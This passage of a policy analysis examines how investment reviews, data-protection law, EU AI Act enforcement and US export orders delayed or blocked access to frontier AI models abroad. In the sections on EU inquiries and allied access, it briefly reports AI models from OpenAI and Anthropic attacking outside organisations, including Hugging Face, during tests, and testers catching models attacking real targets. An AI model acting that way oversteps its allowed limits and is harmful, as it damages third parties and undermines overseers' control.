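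CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, but a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to disclose any case it is involved in. Cerebras, which makes AI chips and runs other companies' models on them, made its case public in its prospectus of 30 September 2024. It had notified CFIUS of an investment by G42, an Abu Dhabi company that was also its largest customer. Cerebras had changed G42's shares to non-voting ones to take the deal outside the committee's powers. It announced clearance on 31 March 2025, six months after the prospectus, and its stock-market listing stalled in the meantime.

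The review delayed funding for a company that supplies AI computing. No developer is known to have launched a model late as a result, and most had other suppliers.

### China's order on Manus

In a more drastic case, China began its review after the deal had closed. Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion on 29 December 2025. Manus makes an application, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and coding, not a frontier model. Its founders started in China and moved the business to Singapore in 2025. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) explains that the move let the parent company get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms.

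Chinese authorities began investigating soon after Meta bought Manus, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. The order came in the spring, more than three months before Manus announced its return to independence on 11 August, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by mid-June.

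Manus kept launching products during the investigation. In February it released personal agents for messaging apps, starting with Telegram, as *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) recounts. Most users could also keep using Manus without interruption after the split. But Manus told "certain users" that it would delete everything they had created since the day Meta bought the company. They had less than two weeks to make copies before the deletion, which Stanciuc (2026) dates to 24 August in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*.

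Users therefore lost data instead of waiting for a product. Manus attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" without naming them, so the Chinese order may not have required it directly. Meta might also have put Manus's technology into its own products if the deal had survived, but nobody has published a planned date for such a product, so any delay cannot be measured.

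### Whether any model came out late

No public record from these inquiries identifies a frontier model that came out later because of them. None of the authorities ordered a provider to postpone a launch, and the companies under review released important models while officials were still working:

| Inquiry | Model released while it was open |
|---|---|
| CMA, Amazon and Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 |
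| CMA, Google and Anthropic | An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 |
| CMA, Microsoft and OpenAI | o1-preview, September 2024; o1, December 2024 |

Google offered the upgraded Claude model to American customers on its own cloud that October, while the CMA was examining that kind of distribution deal. These releases make it very unlikely that the inquiry directly held up a model. But the companies did not publish their original schedules, so a delay of a few weeks can't be ruled out.

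A review could delay a model indirectly by holding up money or computing capacity. Suppose Larch needs 90 days of training on all the chips its provider has planned for. A foreign investor is paying for a third of the chips, and a review holds up that money for the first 60 days. In that time, the provider completes 40 days' worth of training on the other two thirds. The remaining work takes 50 days on all the chips, so training takes 110 days and Larch is 20 days late.

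If a review lasting *t* days holds up a fraction *f* of the chips, and training slows in proportion to the missing chips, the delay is *f* × *t*, here ⅓ × 60 = 20 days. The delay would be the full 60 days if the provider could not start without those chips, and zero if it could borrow the money or rent chips elsewhere.

OpenAI could raise money from investors other than Microsoft. In October 2024, ten months into the CMA's inquiry, it raised $6.6 billion from a group that included Microsoft. In January 2025, before the inquiry closed, OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture that planned to invest an initial $100 billion in American computing infrastructure. Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, eight weeks after the CMA cleared their partnership. There is no public evidence that Amazon waited for that decision, though it might have.

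The CMA's inquiry may even have helped OpenAI get computing power sooner. Microsoft loosened its exclusivity terms while officials were reading Microsoft's internal documents, and this freed OpenAI to seek capacity from other suppliers. The CMA, however, attributed the change to OpenAI's demand for computing power, which was growing fast enough to force a renegotiation without the inquiry.

The FTC may already have better evidence in its files. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to explain how their partnerships affected "decisions around new product releases". Their answers could show whether the clause on simultaneous launches ever delayed a finished model, and for how long. FTC staff had to combine or anonymise confidential material before publishing it, but they could report how many launches were delayed, and the length of each delay, without naming a company.

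## How late models reach users outside the United States

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, measures how long foreign users wait for models by comparing release dates across countries. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies' main concern was European data protection law, and most of the delays had nothing to do with national security.

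### The count of 375 releases

The researchers compared release dates with those in the United States and found that 11% of releases were late or missing in the EU and 7% in the UK. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or absence.

The same model can become available in a region on different dates through different products. Claude 3 Opus reached European and American developers on the same day through its API, the connection programmers use to build a model into their own software, but Europeans had to wait 71 days to use it in Anthropic's web app. During that time, European companies could already sell products based on the model. Claude 3 Opus was then the most capable model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The UK never had to wait for the model at the top of that index.

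Meta's releases were late or missing most often, about 26% of the time in the EU and 15% in the UK. The EU average for all four companies was 11%. Meta gives away the weights of many of its models, so it often withholds them through the licence. In 2024, its licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that could read images excluded people and companies based in the EU.

GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release. This total almost certainly counts a model twice if it came late to both markets, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which add up to 67. The researchers attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. That leaves three without a main cause. Regulation was therefore the main cause of between 82% and 87% of the cases, depending on what caused those three.

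Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially as it applied to training on personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a lawful basis for using such data, and text and pictures collected from the internet contain a lot of it. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text models, probably because faces and voices identify people easily.

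Britain kept broadly the same law when it left the EU, yet it had fewer delays. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. If that is right, European regulators could shorten some delays by explaining earlier what the law requires, without weakening it. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, said policymakers should take delays into account when they design and apply AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). That is reasonable, but policymakers also have to consider the people whose posts and photographs the companies want to use, and a count of late launches doesn't measure any protection those people gained.

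Delays have become rarer. From January to May 2026, the researchers found no publicly released model that came late to the EU or the UK. They suggest this is because the companies now employ experienced compliance staff and have more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators have made the rules clearer.

### What the count leaves out

The reasons for delays are the weakest part of the data, because companies seldom publish their internal discussions. A company that lacks the computing power to serve Europe may prefer to blame EU regulation. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, listed the laws cited for late European launches that year: the Digital Markets Act for Apple, the AI Act for OpenAI and the GDPR for Meta. None of the AI Act's obligations applied yet in 2024. A company might still hold a product back because it expects a rule, but an outsider can't easily distinguish that from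 an excuse. The main finding would still hold if the researchers had wrongly blamed regulation in a quarter of the 56 cases, because regulation would remain the main cause in 42 of the 68.

Government reviews, in the ordinary sense, probably caused few of these delays. The GDPR does not generally require a company to get approval before launching a product. In many cases, the provider probably read the law and decided to wait because it was worried about a fine.

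The study also found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, a result Figueiredo (2026) put in the headline of *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and the European Commission could not yet enforce them.

The method measures how much longer Europeans waited than Americans, so it shows no delay when an American security review holds up both equally. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days in both Boston and Berlin, and ordinary customers in both places waited about 13 days for GPT-5.6. Neither episode would have counted as a European delay, even though the Fable 5 outage began with an order aimed at foreigners.

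Both happened after May, when the data end. The researchers mention them in part, along with three earlier products that went only to selected organisations (GPT 5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind). They conclude that American national security concerns "may pose the greater barrier" to European access today. That is a sensible reading of recent events, but it is based on a handful of cases, not the 375 releases.

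### The European Commission's new powers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The Act's strictest duties apply to the most advanced models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over the AI among the dangers their providers must address. A provider must also notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, but it does not have to wait for permission to launch.

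The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses a provider's safety practices without using formal powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the formal powers are for when those talks are not enough.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Direct effect on European users |
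|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand answers and documents | None |
| Evaluation | Demand access to the model and test it | None |
| Risk measures | Require the provider to reduce a risk | Depends on the repair |
| Market restriction | Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | They may lose access |
| Fine | Charge up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None |

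For a provider with turnover above €500 million, the 3% is the higher figure. Wilson Sonsini points out that a provider can also be fined for refusing access or giving inaccurate answers.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an evaluation works. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. These rights are broader than those of CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute, because both depend on voluntary agreements.

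If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. A provider later gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, but by then the model might already have been off the market for weeks.

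This is the closest European counterpart to the American order of June. Its advantage is that its grounds are in a published law and include an apparent breach of a known duty, whereas Anthropic had no published test to meet. RUSI draws a similar contrast between the EU's statutory evaluations and the classified threshold in the American executive order, but notes the drawback that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A provider may be fined for a weakness it shows the AI Office, while a voluntary tester would give it advice.

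The EU AI Office is also small. Before its new powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. At present, the staff shortage mostly means that some models are not closely examined. If the EU ever required an evaluation before launch, providers would have to wait for staff to become available.

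### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations during tests. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that the Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies the day before its powers took effect.

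On 24 August the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the recipients. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. His firm represents such providers in the EU, and he had found the office very cooperative until then.

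In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Virkkunen said that month that the office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. It isn't clear whether the two companies got a separate set of questions about the incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to the two companies to October, two months after the first requests went out.

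By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's sources, who expected one in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

The main legal doubt is whether the Act covers what happened. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that the exemption covers both companies' incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI had never sold the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The exemption fits less well for the GPT-5.6 model that also took part, because that series had probably been on public sale for some days. The Commission could argue that a provider has a continuing duty to control the risks of a model it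 already sells, even when its own staff are testing it.

Neither inquiry is known to have kept a model from European users. A formal investigation would not by itself block a model, and the obvious remedy for a badly isolated test is better isolation. The inquiries could still delay a launch if a provider kept its next model out of Europe until it knew the outcome. GovAI's count ends too early to show whether any provider has done this.

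### Registration in China

In China, a provider must register a chatbot before opening it to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general-purpose chatbots. The provider applies through the regulator's provincial office and submits information about its training data, blocked keywords and test results. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Baidu, a Chinese search company, presented its Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone 168 days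 later, on 31 August, but the rules were not in force for most of that time and Baidu was still improving the product. Apps built on a registered model go through a simpler local procedure. The measures do not cover services unavailable to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company can offer a model abroad before it may offer it at home. American providers are largely unaffected because OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in China.

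### Allies and companies cut off in June

The American restrictions of 2026 also affected allies. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the export-control order blocked that access days later. Agence Europe names the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as one recipient of the offer.

Banks and other companies abroad had already started late. RUSI notes that Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos on 2 June. A European bank that joined that day started 56 days after an American bank that was among the first partners. The White House's objection to a larger group accounts for at most about five weeks of that delay.

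A delay of weeks could matter. If an American bank uses Mythos to find and repair a flaw but doesn't disclose it, a European bank with the same software stays exposed. If the American bank reports the flaw to the software's maker, the European bank gets the repair too. The harm to organisations without access therefore depends a good deal on how quickly those with access share what they find.

Security teams also had a practical problem when Fable 5 disappeared over a weekend. Some companies had set their automated tools to use Anthropic's newest model by default. Their workflows stopped without warning, Mayur Upadhyaya of the software company APIContext told SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. The companies could have avoided much of this by naming an older Anthropic model as a fallback.

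SC Magazine UK reports that Fable 5 came back after Anthropic introduced a system for verifying nationality. That report is probably wrong, because the Commerce Department had already withdrawn the controls for everyone, so there was no ban on foreigners left to enforce. Chatham House also says the model returned to the public globally.

Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at Marks & Clerk, compares the June order with export controls on chips, which generally set out the restrictions in advance. A buyer in Manchester can account for such rules in a contract, but could hardly have planned for an order that came on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately.

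After the dispute over SK Telecom, the US government had a reason to be wary of foreign partners, and each additional organisation with access gives spies another route to the model. But the June order treated the EU's cybersecurity agency like any other foreign organisation, and Chatham House argues that keeping allied governments and safety institutes away from a model weakens the shared evidence about its dangers. In July, British testers caught Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol attacking real targets, which supports that argument because the testers could not have done this work under the June order.

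A list of trusted countries would be a compromise. The G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June, but RUSI found nothing conclusive in the summit's outcome. Such a scheme would help France and Japan but not Brazil or Kenya, and Chatham House expects it to increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without.

### Whether buyers turn to Chinese or domestic models

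RANE, a risk-analysis company, warns that limits on American models could "hand Chinese rivals a victory" in foreign sales. The argument is plausible because many Chinese models are open-weight. Once a customer has downloaded one, no government can switch it off, a protection that users of Fable 5 lacked.

The available figures do not establish that customers have switched from American models. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face. But downloads are free, and one engineer may download a model many times without using it in a product. Download counts also do not distinguish foreign buyers who gave up on American models from people who never paid for one.

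The timing also weakens the case that American restrictions drove other governments to seek alternatives. RUSI was already describing Singapore's national AI programme as building on Qwen in June, and governments do not usually choose the basis for a national programme within days of an export order. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February, before any of the year's American restrictions. The EU's expert forum on frontier AI first met in April, although the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026), on European competitiveness and sovereignty, came out in July. All of these governments had other reasons to want alternatives, such as price, local languages and a general dislike of depending on foreigners.

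The June order may have strengthened that wish. A group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK plans to build what it calls Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". SC Magazine UK quotes an engineer who says the Gulf states are working together on a strategy that uses open models from France's Mistral and from Alibaba. Both are still plans, and a new frontier model would not be ready in time to help a company that loses its current one next month. In the best-documented replacement of Fable 5, Notion simply switched to an older Anthropic model.

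For the organisations that had used Mythos to find software flaws, Chinese models were a poor substitute, since even Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Companies that wanted a model to summarise contracts had less reason to care about this gap.

If customers do move, some of the danger the restrictions were meant to reduce may move with them. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, cites tests in which DeepSeek's R1 model was highly vulnerable to jailbreaks, and warns that Chinese open models are harder for Western regulators to reach. The AI Act also exempts open models from some duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Compliance with the remaining duties is low. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* searched in August for the training-data summaries that the Act requires providers to publish, and found only one from a Chinese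 provider, MiniMax.

A proper test of whether the order pushed foreign companies toward Chinese or domestic models would need purchasing records. Researchers could compare foreign companies that relied on Anthropic before 12 June with similar companies that relied on a provider the order did not touch, and measure the share of each group's spending that went to Chinese or domestic models over the following year. If the share rose more in the first group, the order would be a likely cause. The comparison would have to begin with companies in the same country and industry, because new Chinese models attracted customers on their own merits that summer. The GPT-5.6 preview two weeks after the order would also complicate the results, because it gave OpenAI's customers their own reason to look for a backup. Cloud companies that sell several providers' models already have most of the records.
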